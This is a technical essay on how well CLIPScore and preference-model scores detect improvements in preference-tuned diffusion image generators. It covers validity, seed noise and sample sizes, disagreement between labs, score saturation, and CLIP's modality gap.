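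The aesthetic predictor, however, gave MAPO's images the higher score in 66% to 70% of pairs in both of the larger studies. If MAPO mainly made the pictures prettier, a flat CLIPScore is the correct result, as it would be after SPO. It is also unclear whether people prefer MAPO's images. In the SmPO paper's user study of six people, MAPO and the base model each received 3% of the votes for best overall. That is about nine votes each, which is far too few to rank them, but the result does not support the rises in HPSv2, ImageReward and the aesthetic score that the same paper reports for MAPO.

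A second example is harder to explain. When Kang and colleagues applied their own method to SDXL and tested it on HPDv2 prompts, HPSv2 favoured the tuned model in 84.6% of pairs (SRM 1.02), but CLIPScore did so in only 51.1% (SRM 0.03) and the aesthetic predictor in only 52.0%. The tuned images may have improved in a way that neither CLIPScore nor the aesthetic predictor measures well, such as having fewer deformed hands, or HPSv2 may have risen for reasons that people wouldn't care about.

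On HPDv2 prompts, the new method's CLIPScore win rate was lower than that of ordinary Diffusion-DPO, at 51.1% against 54.9% for SDXL and 57.8% against 59.5% for SD1.5. This is odder still because the new method emphasises the steps that settle the layout, which might be expected to improve agreement in particular. Kang and colleagues show examples in which only their method gets the content right, including a flamingo reading a book beside a stack of books, but these are selected SD1.5 images and don't show what happened on average with SDXL. They explain the CLIPScore results by pointing out that CLIP was not trained to predict human preferences, which is true but leaves open whether agreement improved.

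In the third case, Li and colleagues report that SD3.5-M's mean CLIPScore on the HPS prompts fell slightly after Diffusion-DPO, from 37.33 to 37.22, yet the tuned model won 57.75% of the pairs. This can happen if many prompts gain a little and fewer prompts lose more. For instance, if 58 prompts gain 1 point and 42 lose 1.64 points, the average change is −0.11. It can't happen if the changes are normally distributed, because a win rate above 50% then always goes with a positive mean. The formula would turn 57.75% into an SRM of 0.20, although the mean fell, so it is worth checking the sign of the mean change before trusting an SRM that comes from a win rate.

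SD3.5-M, the newest of the three generators, also breaks the table's pattern of CLIPScore responding less than PickScore. On PartiPrompts, Diffusion-DPO won 62.6% of pairs by CLIPScore and 59.1% by PickScore. On the HPS prompts, DMPO won 63.75% by both scores. The pattern can't be treated as a general rule without explaining this exception. The gains in SD3.5-M may have had more to do with content, or PickScore, which was trained on images from older generators, may have trouble distinguishing between good images made by a newer one.

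### Do preference models have an unfair advantage?

PickScore and most of the tuned models above learned from the same dataset of human choices, Pick-a-Pic. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) cites PickScore's strong correlation with human preference as a reason for using it, but the shared data is also a reason for caution. Suppose the people who used the Pick-a-Pic application were unusually fond of saturated colours. Tuning on their choices would make images more saturated, and PickScore would rise because it had learned the same preference, even though other people might see no improvement. The SmPO paper comes close to stating this problem when it describes PickScore as a source of pseudo-labels from the Pick-a-Pic dataset.

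Two experiments suggest how much this matters. In the first, *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (SmPO) takes pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic but uses an automatic scorer to choose the winners. The median PickScore of SD1.5 rose by 1.25 when PickScore chose the winners, by 1.04 when HPSv2.1 (a later version of HPSv2) did, and by 0.95 when CLIP did. So at least three-quarters of the gain remained when neither PickScore nor the Pick-a-Pic voters had chosen the winners. The images still came from Pick-a-Pic, so the experiment doesn't remove every connection between PickScore and the tuning data.

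*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) presents DDSPO, a method that can train a generator without human choices or Pick-a-Pic images. A language model rewrites a prompt so that it would produce an uglier picture, and the generator learns to denoise as it would for the original prompt rather than the rewritten one. Trained this way, SDXL's PickScore rose from 22.27 to 22.70. With Pick-a-Pic data, it reached 22.71. The human data made more difference on SD1.5, where PickScore rose by 0.36 with it and 0.21 without it.

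Shared training data may inflate PickScore somewhat, but it can't account for most of the gap between PickScore and CLIPScore. HPSv2 learned from a different set of choices, and its win rates are about as high as PickScore's. For SDXL, they are higher in every row of the table. MAPO trained on Pick-a-Pic choices, as PickScore did, and its PickScore still hardly moved.

A wider version of the objection is harder to answer. Even when they share no data, preference models and preference tuning both target people's choices, while CLIPScore has a narrower target. Of the five scores Li and colleagues use, only the three preference models were trained to predict human preference from an image and its prompt, though the paper describes all five that way.

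CLIPScore is sometimes part of the training target too. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), the generator makes eight images for each prompt, five scorers including CLIP rank them, and the average rank determines the training pairs. The same five scorers then evaluate the tuned model, so a rise in any of their scores is expected and is weak evidence that people would notice an improvement.

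### Is the rest of the gain in appearance?

Tuning may also have improved mainly how the images look, which would raise the preference models' scores more than CLIPScore. The DDSPO experiments show that preference models respond to improvements in either appearance or agreement. One version of the method targeted agreement by randomly deleting 40% to 70% of the words in a prompt and training the generator away from the shortened version. Another targeted beauty, using the uglified prompts. GenEval, which automatically checks objects, numbers and colours, measured agreement.

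| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.5% | 21.11 | 26.88 |
| Tuned for agreement | 50.5% | 21.36 | 27.28 |
| Tuned for beauty | 47.6% | 21.39 | 27.51 |

Tuning for agreement raised GenEval by three percentage points more than tuning for beauty did, but PickScore was almost the same for the two tuned models. A developer who saw only a PickScore of about 21.4 couldn't tell which kind of improvement had taken place. The paper uses PickScore and HPSv2 to measure aesthetic quality, and it measures agreement with GenEval and a similar benchmark. The table also shows that tuning for beauty improved GenEval, so the two qualities are hard to separate in practice.

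The aesthetic predictor's results give mixed support to the idea that appearance explains the difference. On SD1.5, models tuned with Diffusion-DPO scored higher in 61% to 70% of pairs. On SDXL with Pick-a-Pic prompts, the tuned model scored higher in only 50.9% of pairs, although PickScore and HPSv2 had both risen clearly. The SDXL images may still have looked better, because the predictor gives one number for general attractiveness and may not reflect a repaired hand or a cleaner edge, but we can't assume that appearance explains the gain.

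There is also evidence that image-text agreement contributes to preference scores. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* compares a generator's denoising error for an image under its own prompt with the error under a mismatched one. A wider difference means the generator has better learned which text belongs to which image. Models with a wider difference also produced images that preference models scored higher. This is a correlation between models, though, and better training could have improved the difference and the preference scores separately.

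Image editing offers a more direct comparison, since an edit is meant to make a picture match a new text. Li and colleagues added noise to existing pictures and had their models denoise them under an instruction or a new description. On 1,000 examples from the InstructPix2Pix benchmark, DMPO raised the mean CLIPScore from 25.57 to 28.79 and won 75.5% of pairs against the base model. Its win rate was 81.3% by PickScore and 80.6% by HPSv2. The SRM was 0.69 for CLIPScore, 0.89 for PickScore and 0.86 for HPSv2, a far smaller gap than in ordinary generation. The mean aesthetic score barely changed. CLIPScore can evidently move a good deal when the content of an image changes. However, it compares the result only with the text, so an edit that satisfied the instruction but wiped out the original picture would score well, even though the person who requested it would be unhappy with the result.

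A failed training run provides contrary evidence. When Kang and colleagues made the learning rate for Diffusion-DPO on SD1.5 five times higher, the model collapsed. Its images still scored higher than the base model's in 32% of pairs on CLIPScore, 20% on PickScore and 15% on HPSv2, with SRMs of −0.46, −0.83 and −1.02 respectively. CLIPScore therefore detected the damage, but less strongly than two of the three preference models. The third, ImageReward, scored the collapsed model higher in 36% of pairs. Collapse spoils both looks and content, so this result doesn't show how CLIPScore responds to agreement alone, but it makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to CLIPScore's insensitivity to beauty.

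### What people thought of the match

For SD1.5, Li and colleagues asked people to judge image-text agreement separately from preference and appeal. They drew 100 prompts in equal parts from their three test sets and generated one image per prompt with each model. They then paired the DMPO images with those of the base model and of four other tuned models, giving 500 pairs. Two or three annotators, who didn't know which model had made which image, answered three questions about each pair: which image they preferred given the prompt, which was more appealing regardless of the prompt, and which matched the text better.

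Human raters preferred DMPO to all five of the models it was compared with on all three questions. They judged that its images matched the prompts better than the base model's did, and CLIPScore rose too. Measured by CLIPScore, DMPO's win rate over the base model was 65.6% on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, 61.0% on the HPS prompts and 62.0% on PartiPrompts. CLIPScore therefore detected the direction of the gain.

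Which score looks most sensitive depends on which two models are compared. Against three other tuned models (Diffusion-KTO, DSPO and plain fine-tuning on the winning images), DMPO's win rates across the three prompt sets were 47% to 51% on HPSv2, 53% to 59% on CLIPScore and 65% to 69% on PickScore. People also saw a difference that appeared in CLIPScore but not in HPSv2, even though HPSv2 had separated the same models from the base far more widely.

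This user study can't fully measure responsiveness because DMPO won every comparison, and calculating an AUC also requires pairs of models that don't differ in image-text agreement. Including MAPO, whose CLIPScore stayed flat while its aesthetic score rose, would have made the study more informative.

The SmPO paper also reports both human votes and automatic scores, and its results are less favourable to CLIPScore. When participants chose the image that best matched the text, SmPO received 67% of the votes, while Diffusion-DPO, MAPO and the SDXL base model shared the other 33%. SmPO therefore received at least twice as many votes as any one of them. Yet it had the higher CLIPScore in only 56% of pairs against the base model, and in 51% to 52% against Diffusion-DPO. It had the higher HPSv2.1 score in more than 92% of pairs against the base model. If the participants judged the match accurately,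 CLIPScore missed most of SmPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO.

People who like a picture tend to rate its other qualities more highly, which psychologists call a halo effect, so higher human ratings for agreement with the text may not mean that agreement improved. In *ADT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2025) tuned three generators to produce images resembling those of Midjourney, a commercial service known for attractive pictures. They used no preference data. Five experts then ranked these images against images from the base models and from ordinary fine-tuning, once for quality and once for agreement with the text. With SD1.5 and its usual sampler, the new method won 85% of the time on quality and 79% on agreement. With Stable Diffusion 3 it won 66% and 64%. Its win rates put the five tested combinations of generator and sampler in the same order for quality as for agreement.

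Both qualities may have improved together, since the training images came with matching captions. But the same pattern would appear if the experts had partly judged agreement by how good the picture looked. If the six participants in the SmPO study did so too, their 67% overstates the improvement in agreement, and part of the gap between that figure and CLIPScore's 56% comes from how they judged. Answers to checkable questions, such as how many dogs are in the picture or whether the cat is above the dog, would depend less on how good the picture looks than answers to which image fits the text better.

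## Reliability: how much the scores move when nothing has improved

Two sets of images generated by the same untuned model, from the same prompts but with different random seeds, will have different average CLIPScores. The model hasn't changed, so the difference is noise. A higher score after tuning is weak evidence of improvement unless the gain is clearly larger than this noise.

CLIPScore always gives the same score for the same image and prompt, so the noise comes from the images, and checking a result requires generating new ones. Vision-language models that grade images in words can give the same image different grades, so *Complex-Edit* (2025), a benchmark for image editing, averages several gradings of each image. It reports that making the grader almost deterministic slightly reduced its agreement with human scores.

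### Where the variation comes from

In generalizability theory, the facets, or sources of variation, for these scores are the prompts, seeds, generation settings, CLIP checkpoint and tuning run.

*SHIFT* (2026), a paper on removing a concept such as Snoopy from a generator, gives a direct estimate of seed noise. For each of six concepts, it averages CLIPScore over 80 prompts and repeats the measurement with nine seeds. For the unmodified model, the standard deviation (SD) of these averages ranged from 0.24 to 0.62 points across concepts. The typical SD was 0.46, which corresponds to an SD of about 4.1 points for a single image if a seed affects each prompt independently.

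About one time in 14, two runs of that unmodified model would therefore differ by more than 1.17 points, the gain that Diffusion-DPO brought to SDXL on the Pick-a-Pic prompts. With 500 prompts instead of 80, seed noise would almost never produce a difference that large.

Some of this noise may have little to do with what the images show. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) applied a simple perturbation to images from Stable Diffusion 3 and found that CLIPScore shifted by 0.74 on average and 7.30 at most. Averaging over many images wouldn't remove such shifts if tuning changed every image in the same way.

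In the same paper, CLIPScore's ranking of two generators, PixArt and SD1.5, changed with the seed even with 1,000 prompts. The paper cites this as a reason to trust the metric less, but a good metric would also rank the generators inconsistently if they matched their prompts about equally well. The reversals count against CLIPScore only if people can see that one generator matches its prompts better.

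Prompts also add variation, because some score high with almost any generator and others score low. Using more prompts and seeds reduces the noise from both. But a study usually keeps the same settings and checkpoint throughout, so their effect is the same in every image and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

Scores can differ between tuning runs of the same method. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated their tuning method three times in each of several experiments and scored the results with Soft-TIFA, a question-answering metric that runs from 0 to 100. On SD3.5-M, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points across experiments. A released checkpoint comes from a single run, so scoring it on more prompts gives a more precise result for that checkpoint but doesn't tell us how a second run of the same method would have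 turned out.

### How large a gain has to be

For SDXL with Diffusion-DPO, the changes in CLIPScore have an SD of about 4.3 points and an SRM of 0.27. The smallest detectable difference follows from the SD:

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD of the changes / √pairs.

Adding 0.84 to the earlier formula's 1.96 raises the chance of detecting a gain of exactly this size from 50% to 80%. The same formula works for PickScore, whose changes have a standard deviation of about 0.75.

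| Independent pairs | CLIPScore: smallest detectable difference | As a share of the 1.17 gain | PickScore: smallest detectable difference | As a share of the 0.45 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.20 | 103% | 0.21 | 47% |
| 500 | 0.54 | 46% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 2,500 | 0.24 | 21% | 0.04 | 9% |

Detecting a gain takes (2.80 / SRM)² pairs. For the Diffusion-DPO gain, that is 106 pairs with CLIPScore and 22 with PickScore. With 100 prompts, a common size for user studies, CLIPScore would miss this gain about one time in five. Detecting a gain half as large with CLIPScore would take four times as many pairs, or about 420.

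The standard deviation also depends on the prompts. The same calculation from the results of Kang and colleagues gives about 3.4 points on HPDv2 and 5.2 on PartiPrompts. With 500 pairs, the smallest detectable difference would therefore be 0.42 points on HPDv2 and 0.65 on PartiPrompts.

MAPO's CLIPScore gain of 0.08 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts is far below any of these thresholds. If its score changes also have an SD of 4.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.25 when all 2,500 pairs are treated as independent, and from −0.30 to 0.46 when only the 500 prompts are. Both intervals exclude a gain of half a point, so on that assumption any increase in MAPO's average CLIPScore was probably smaller than that, though MAPO may have made improvements that CLIPScore can't detect.

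### Why shared prompts and seeds help

These figures assume that each tuned image is compared with a base image from the same prompt and seed. Without pairing, the noise would be much larger. The error bars of Kang and colleagues imply that single-image scores have an SD of about 6.5 points for SDXL and 6.0 for the tuned model. The SD of the difference between two images is

SD of the changes = √(SD_base² + SD_tuned² − 2 × r × SD_base × SD_tuned),

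where r is the correlation between the paired scores. With unrelated images, r is 0 and the result is 8.8 points. The observed 4.3 implies a correlation of about 0.77. Detecting the 1.17-point gain would take about 450 images from each model without pairing, compared with 106 with it.

Sharing prompts removes the differences between easy and hard prompts. Sharing seeds helps because a tuned model that starts from the same noise as its base model often produces a similar composition. If the dog in the prompt ends up half hidden behind a tree in one picture, it may be half hidden in the other too, so the effect on the score difference largely cancels. The seed noise in *SHIFT* suggests that the SD would be at least 5.8 points with shared prompts but different seeds. This estimate is rough because it comes from another experiment with other prompts.

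Seed pairing stops helping when the generators are unrelated, because the same seed then leads to unrelated pictures. Even one model can produce different images from the same seed. Li, Chen and colleagues scored 82 versions of SD3.5-M twice, with the same seed but different batch sizes and numerical rounding. The two Soft-TIFA scores typically differed by 1.8 points, which they convert to a noise of 1.3 points per run. For another generator, FLUX.2-klein, the noise was 2.4 points. Using four images per prompt instead of one reduced the noise to 0.6 points for SD3.5-M and 1.2 for FLUX.2-klein.

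The conversion assumes that the two runs are independent. If their images were still partly alike, as expected with a shared seed, the noise from changing the seed would be larger than 1.3 and 2.4.

### Five images of one prompt are not five prompts

Kang and colleagues' 2,500 pairs come from 500 prompts with five seeds each. If tuning helps with a prompt about a flamingo reading a book, it will probably help with most of the five flamingo images. The fifth pair then adds less information than a pair from a new prompt would. With m images per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the changes for the same prompt,

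effective number of pairs = total pairs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If ρ is 0, all 2,500 pairs are independent and the smallest detectable difference is 0.24. If ρ is 0.2, they are equivalent to about 1,390 independent pairs and the difference rises to 0.32. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to 833 and the difference is 0.42. If ρ is 1, meaning all five seeds always show the same change, they are equivalent to 500 and the difference is 0.54. Anyone who has the individual scores can calculate ρ, but the win rates and mean scores are not enough.

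The published error bars appear to be calculated as if every image were independent. For SD1.5, the bar is 0.12 with 2,500 Pick-a-Pic images from 500 prompts, and 0.14 with about 1,600 PartiPrompts images, one per prompt. Multiplying each bar by the square root of the number of images gives similar SDs, 6.0 and 5.7. Using the 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts instead of the 2,500 images would give an implausible SD of 2.7.

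Such an error bar is too wide for judging the model on these 500 prompts alone and too narrow for judging it on prompts of this kind in general. Suppose scores for single images have an SD of 6.0 and seeds alone produce an SD of 4.1, as in *SHIFT*. The published error in the average score is 0.12. For these 500 prompts alone, the error is about 0.08, because the prompts would be the same next time. For prompts of this kind in general, it is about 0.21.

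*ORCA* (2026), a paper on compositional errors in image generation, calculates its error bars for GenEval in a similar way. It repeatedly draws random samples from all 2,212 image results, four for each of 553 prompts. To measure uncertainty about new prompts, it would have to draw whole prompts, keeping each prompt's four images together. Li, Chen and colleagues come closer to this by reporting gains with standard errors across prompts. In one group of SD3.5-M prompts, for example, their method raised Soft-TIFA by 8.2 points over the base model, with a standard error of 1.4.

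### Two groups measure the same models

Kang and colleagues tested the publicly released versions of several tuned models, and Li and colleagues, whose paper introduced DMPO, tested the same ones. Their results show how much a gain can vary between laboratories when the model is the same. Each cell below gives the CLIPScore gain found by Kang and colleagues, followed by the gain found by Li and colleagues.

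| Released model | Pick-a-Pic | PartiPrompts | HPD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 0.68 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.71 |
| SD1.5, Diffusion-KTO | 1.24 / 1.29 | 1.09 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.89 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 1.17 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.37 | 0.41 / 1.15 |
| SDXL, MAPO | 0.08 / 0.06 | −0.04 / 0.10 | −0.28 / 0.26 |

For SD1.5, the two groups never differ by more than 0.23 points. For SDXL with Diffusion-DPO, they agree on the Pick-a-Pic prompts but differ by 0.48 on PartiPrompts and 0.74 on the HPD prompts.

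Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the larger gap. Li and colleagues seem to have used one image for each of 400 HPD prompts, since nearly all their win rates on that set are multiples of 0.25%. If so, the standard error of their gain is about 0.19. For Kang and colleagues, it is between 0.08 and 0.17, depending on how much using five seeds reduces it. The gap of 0.74 is about three times the combined standard error, and the gap of 0.48 on PartiPrompts is 2.7 times.

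The choice of prompts can't easily explain the PartiPrompts gap, because both groups used the full set of about 1,600. It might contribute to the HPD gap. Li and colleagues describe their HPD source as 98,807 images from 25,205 prompts, which doesn't match the 433,760 images of HPDv2. The two groups may therefore have drawn their 400 prompts from different collections.

The generation settings differ too. At each step, a generator usually predicts the noise both with and without the prompt, and then exaggerates the difference:

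prediction used = prediction without prompt + γ × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

The guidance scale γ controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Both groups set it to 7.5 for SD1.5, and the gains they report for that model agree. For SDXL, Li and colleagues kept 7.5, while Kang and colleagues used 5.0. Both used 50 denoising steps throughout.

Guidance is therefore a plausible explanation, but something else probably differed as well. Stronger guidance should bring images closer to their prompts, yet the untuned SDXL scored 0.2 to 1.1 points lower for Li and colleagues on all three sets. The two groups may have used different CLIP checkpoints, since neither says which one it used. (Vysotskyi and colleagues specify ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels.) But the two groups' scores for the untuned SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic are 32.59 and 32.54, and different checkpoints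 would be unlikely to agree so closely. Running both SDXL models at both guidance scales with one checkpoint would show how much guidance matters.

MAPO's reversal on the HPD prompts is less puzzling, because it seems to come from 400 images rather than 2,000. Kang and colleagues give it an error bar of 0.23 instead of the usual 0.10, and its win rates are all multiples of 0.25%.

Differences between laboratories affect raw scores more than gains. On PartiPrompts, Kang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that Diffusion-DPO raised SD1.5's CLIPScore by 0.60, but the untuned model scored 32.70 in Kang's study and 33.22 in Li's. Subtracting Li's untuned score from Kang's tuned score of 33.30 would give a gain of only 0.08. Whatever raised the scores in Li's study raised them equally for both models, so it cancels when each group subtracts its own baseline.

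### Gains of a few tenths of a point

Many papers report gains much smaller than 1.17 and give no error bars. Shen and colleagues tuned generators to imitate Midjourney images. They also measured CLIPScore on 5,000 prompts for the base models, ordinary fine-tuning and their own method, ADT. DDIM and DPM-Solver++ are samplers, the numerical procedures that carry out the denoising steps.

| Generator and sampler | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ADT | ADT's gain over base |
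|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, DDIM | 33.24 | 33.39 | 33.46 | +0.22 |
| SD1.5, DPM-Solver++ | 33.13 | 33.30 | 33.40 | +0.27 |
| SDXL, DDIM | 36.77 | 37.08 | 37.59 | +0.82 |
| SDXL, DPM-Solver++ | 37.12 | 37.49 | 37.58 | +0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 35.47 | 36.16 | 36.41 | +0.94 |

These gains are less doubtful than they look. If the score changes have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, as with Diffusion-DPO, the smallest detectable difference with 5,000 pairs is 0.17. If the images share prompts but not seeds, the smallest detectable difference is at least 0.23. Four of the five gains over the base model exceed both thresholds, and the fifth, 0.22, is just below the higher one.

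ADT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning is harder to establish. In three of the five rows it is 0.07, 0.10 and 0.09 points, all below 0.17. ADT is ahead in all five rows, which is some evidence that it is better. If the two methods were equally good and the rows were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 32. But the rows share their prompts, so the evidence is weaker than that.

Changing the sampler can change the score by more than some of these gains. Switching from DDIM with 50 steps to DPM-Solver++ with 30 raised the untuned SDXL's score by 0.35 points. The two ADT versions of SDXL, each trained and tested with its own sampler, scored almost the same, so ADT's gain is 0.82 with DDIM and 0.46 with DPM-Solver++. Nearly all of that difference comes from the base model's score. For SD1.5, the same switch lowered the base score by 0.11. A sampler's effect therefore depends on the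 model, and subtracting a baseline doesn't always remove it.

Limited computing is one reason papers omit error bars. *Diff-Aid* (2026), which presents a way to improve images during generation without retraining the model, reports gains on several preference models but no measure of uncertainty, because repeating the runs would have taken too much computing. Only repeated runs can measure some kinds of variation, but evaluators can calculate a basic error bar from the image scores they already have. They average the score changes within each prompt, take the standard deviation of those averages and divide it by the square root of the number of prompts.

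## Saturation: how much room the scores have left to rise

Even a precise score can't detect an improvement if it has no room to rise. Researchers call such a score saturated, but they use the word for four different problems.

| Problem | How it can hide a tuning gain | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: many images already have the highest possible score | An image improves but its score stays the same | Look for mistakes in images with the top score |
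| Narrow band: good and bad images have similar scores | The gain is small compared with the noise | Divide the gain by the standard deviation of the changes |
| Solved prompts: the base model already gets nearly every prompt right | The model improves on harder prompts that the test doesn't include | Have people mark the base model's images |
| Outdated judge: the program that marks the images rejects correct ones | Tuning corrects an image but the program still fails it | Have people mark the images that the program failed |

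Human pass/fail judgments distinguish three of these problems. If people and the metric both pass nearly all of the base model's images, the model has already solved the prompts. If the metric passes nearly all of them but people find mistakes, the metric has reached its ceiling. If people pass many images that the metric fails, the judge is outdated. Checking whether scores fall in a narrow band does not require human judgments.

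### Scores piled up at the maximum

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) compared 12 metrics on 2,400 generated images, using prompts that specified things like the colours, shapes, positions and numbers of objects. The five question-answering metrics often gave scores close to 1, the highest possible value, while CLIPScore mostly gave scores between 0.25 and 0.5.

The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and other generators of that period, which make many mistakes on such prompts. The scores are therefore probably high more because the metrics are lenient than because the images match the prompts.

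A lenient metric can miss much of a tuning gain. Suppose a base model makes one image for each of 100 prompts, and a question-answering metric gives 80 of the images full marks. People find mistakes in 30 of those 80 and in all of the other 20. Tuning then corrects half of the 50 faulty images. The number of images people judge correct rises from 50 to 75, but the number with full marks rises only from 80 to 90, because 15 of the 25 corrected images already had full marks.

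CLIPScore has no comparable ceiling. The seed noise in *SHIFT* suggests that scores for different images of the same prompt have a standard deviation of about 4 points. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of eight images will score nearly 6 points above the average for its prompt. An untuned model can therefore produce images that score well above its average.

A score may still have room to rise even if its average stays flat after tuning. SD3.5-M's average CLIPScore barely changed after Diffusion-DPO, but DMPO's images had higher CLIPScores than the same base model's images in most pairs.

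### Why good matches stay far below a cosine of 1

A perfect match could in principle have a cosine of 1, or a CLIPScore of 100, but scores rarely go much above 40. One reason is that CLIP places images and sentences in separate regions of its embedding space, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap on 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs. The centre of the image embeddings was 0.82 away from the centre of the text embeddings. This distance limits how high the average cosine can be. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so for an image x and its caption y,

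‖x − y‖² = 2 × (1 − cos(x, y)).

The average squared distance between images and their captions is at least the squared distance between the two centres, which is 0.82² = 0.67, so the average cosine can't exceed 1 − 0.67/2 = 0.66. COCO photographs and their captions have an average cosine of about 0.30. The distance between the centres accounts for roughly half of the shortfall from 1, and differences between individual images and their captions account for the rest.

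Part of the gap exists before training begins. A network with random weights maps almost any input into a narrow cone of directions, and CLIP's two encoders have different cones because they start with different weights. But training can also create a gap. Liang and colleagues trained a CLIP model that started with almost no gap (0.04) and ended with a gap of 0.75.

The training objective helps to explain this. For each image i, CLIP turns its cosines with all the captions in the batch into a probability for the right caption:

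P_i = exp(a_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(a_ij / τ).

Here a_ij is the cosine between image i and caption j, and τ is the temperature, which determines how much small differences in cosine affect the probability. CLIP's temperature falls to 0.01 during training. Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the probability unchanged.

Suppose the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 and the other 32,767 captions in the batch all have a cosine of 0.15. At a temperature of 0.01, the right caption gets a probability of 99%. Raising its cosine from 0.30 to 1 could add only one percentage point, so training does little to push the cosines of good matches closer to 1.

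Ranking mistakes also tend to compress the cosines. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) shows that at a low temperature τ, the penalty for ranking a wrong caption first is roughly the amount by which its cosine exceeds the right caption's, divided by τ. With τ = 0.01, a wrong caption that leads by 0.05 incurs a penalty of about 5. Halving all the differences between cosines reduces the penalty to about 2.5, even though the wrong caption still ranks first.

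Mager and colleagues also produced a gap without any text by training two encoders with identical starting weights on pictures of handwritten digits. The two sets of embeddings ended 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.07 apart at 0.09. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) likewise attributes the gap to this kind of training rather than to the difference between images and text. The cause is still in dispute, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several other explanations, including insufficient training and problems in the training data.

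CLIP can match images with captions well even when its cosines are low. Mager and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO with a modified objective that reduced the gap from 0.88 to 0.12. The model ranked the right caption first about 76% of the time, almost the same as with ordinary training. Raising the temperature to 0.70 nearly eliminated the gap, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, fell from 51.9% to 15.5%. A CLIPScore of 30 therefore doesn't mean an image is a 30% match, and a version of CLIP with higher cosines would not necessarily be a better metric.

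### Does the narrow band matter?

Ross and colleagues show how close different generators' average scores can be. They generated 11,525 images per model from COCO captions and scored them with CLIPScore and TIFA. TIFA is the percentage of questions about the prompt that a vision-language model answers as expected.

| Source of images | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE, the weakest generator | 28.9 | 64.7 |
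| Real photographs | 30.6 | 83.0 |
| Latent diffusion model, version 2 | 31.0 | 79.1 |
| Latent diffusion model, version 1 | 31.2 | 79.2 |
| Diffusion model that uses CLIP embeddings, the strongest generator | 31.7 | 85.3 |

The weakest and strongest generators differ by only 2.8 points on CLIPScore, compared with 20.6 points on TIFA. Kasaei and colleagues argue that CLIPScore's narrow range makes differences in quality hard to distinguish.

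As far as random noise is concerned, a narrow band of scores does not make gains harder to detect if the noise is equally small. Multiplying every CLIPScore by ten would multiply both the gains and the noise by ten, leaving the standardised response mean (SRM) unchanged. Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's PickScore by fewer points than its CLIPScore, but detecting the gain with PickScore took only about a fifth as many image pairs.

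Averaging over many images also makes small differences detectable. If single-image scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, as they did for SD1.5 on other prompts, 11,525 unpaired images per model are enough to detect a difference of about 0.22 points. The 2.8-point difference between the weakest and strongest generators is more than ten times as large.

However, averaging doesn't remove errors that affect every image in the same way. A simple perturbation shifted the scores of Stable Diffusion 3 images by an average of 0.74 points, about a quarter of the difference between the weakest and strongest generators in the table. If tuning lowered every image's score by that much, the drop could cancel out a real gain in prompt agreement.

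The band may also be narrower for good matches than for bad ones. Ross and colleagues saw a large drop in CLIPScore when they paired prompts with random images. But preference tuning more often improves an image that already shows most of what the prompt describes, and rarely fixes a completely wrong one. CLIP's training does little to reward separating a good match from a slightly better one once both score well above the wrong captions. This fits CLIPScore's weak results on Pascal-50S when both captions were correct.

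Rounding can also hide a gain. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) compares six generators and reports their HPSv2 scores on photographic prompts to two decimal places, which leaves only three different scores (0.28, 0.29 and 0.30). Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's HPSv2 by 0.006 on the same scale, a gain that rounding could hide even though the tuned model won 73% of the pairs.

### Generated images that outscore photographs

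Three of the four generators in the table have a higher average CLIPScore than real photographs. Taken literally, this would mean that their images match captions better than the photographs those captions were written to describe.

People disagree about how well an image matches its caption. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to rate how well images matched 1,000 COCO captions. Three people rated each image on a five-point scale. The CLIPScores below are the paper's published scores divided by 2.5 and multiplied by 100.

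| Source of images | Human rating of the match | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.78 | 30.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.35 | 31.2 |
| LAFITE | 3.73 | 32.8 |
| CogView2 | 3.55 | 27.2 |
| GLIDE | 2.96 | 27.2 |

The problem with CLIPScore in Otani and colleagues' study seems to be validity, because the score partly measures something other than the match that people see. Otani and colleagues conclude that CLIPScore is "already saturated", since it fails to separate Stable Diffusion's images from photographs, but a lack of room doesn't explain these results well. LAFITE scored higher than the photographs, so the scale did not end there. (LAFITE's training used CLIP, which may have inflated its score.) CogView2 and GLIDE have the same CLIPScore, even though people rated CogView2's images as clearly better matches. Both models are at the bottom of the table, so they had plenty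 of room to score higher.

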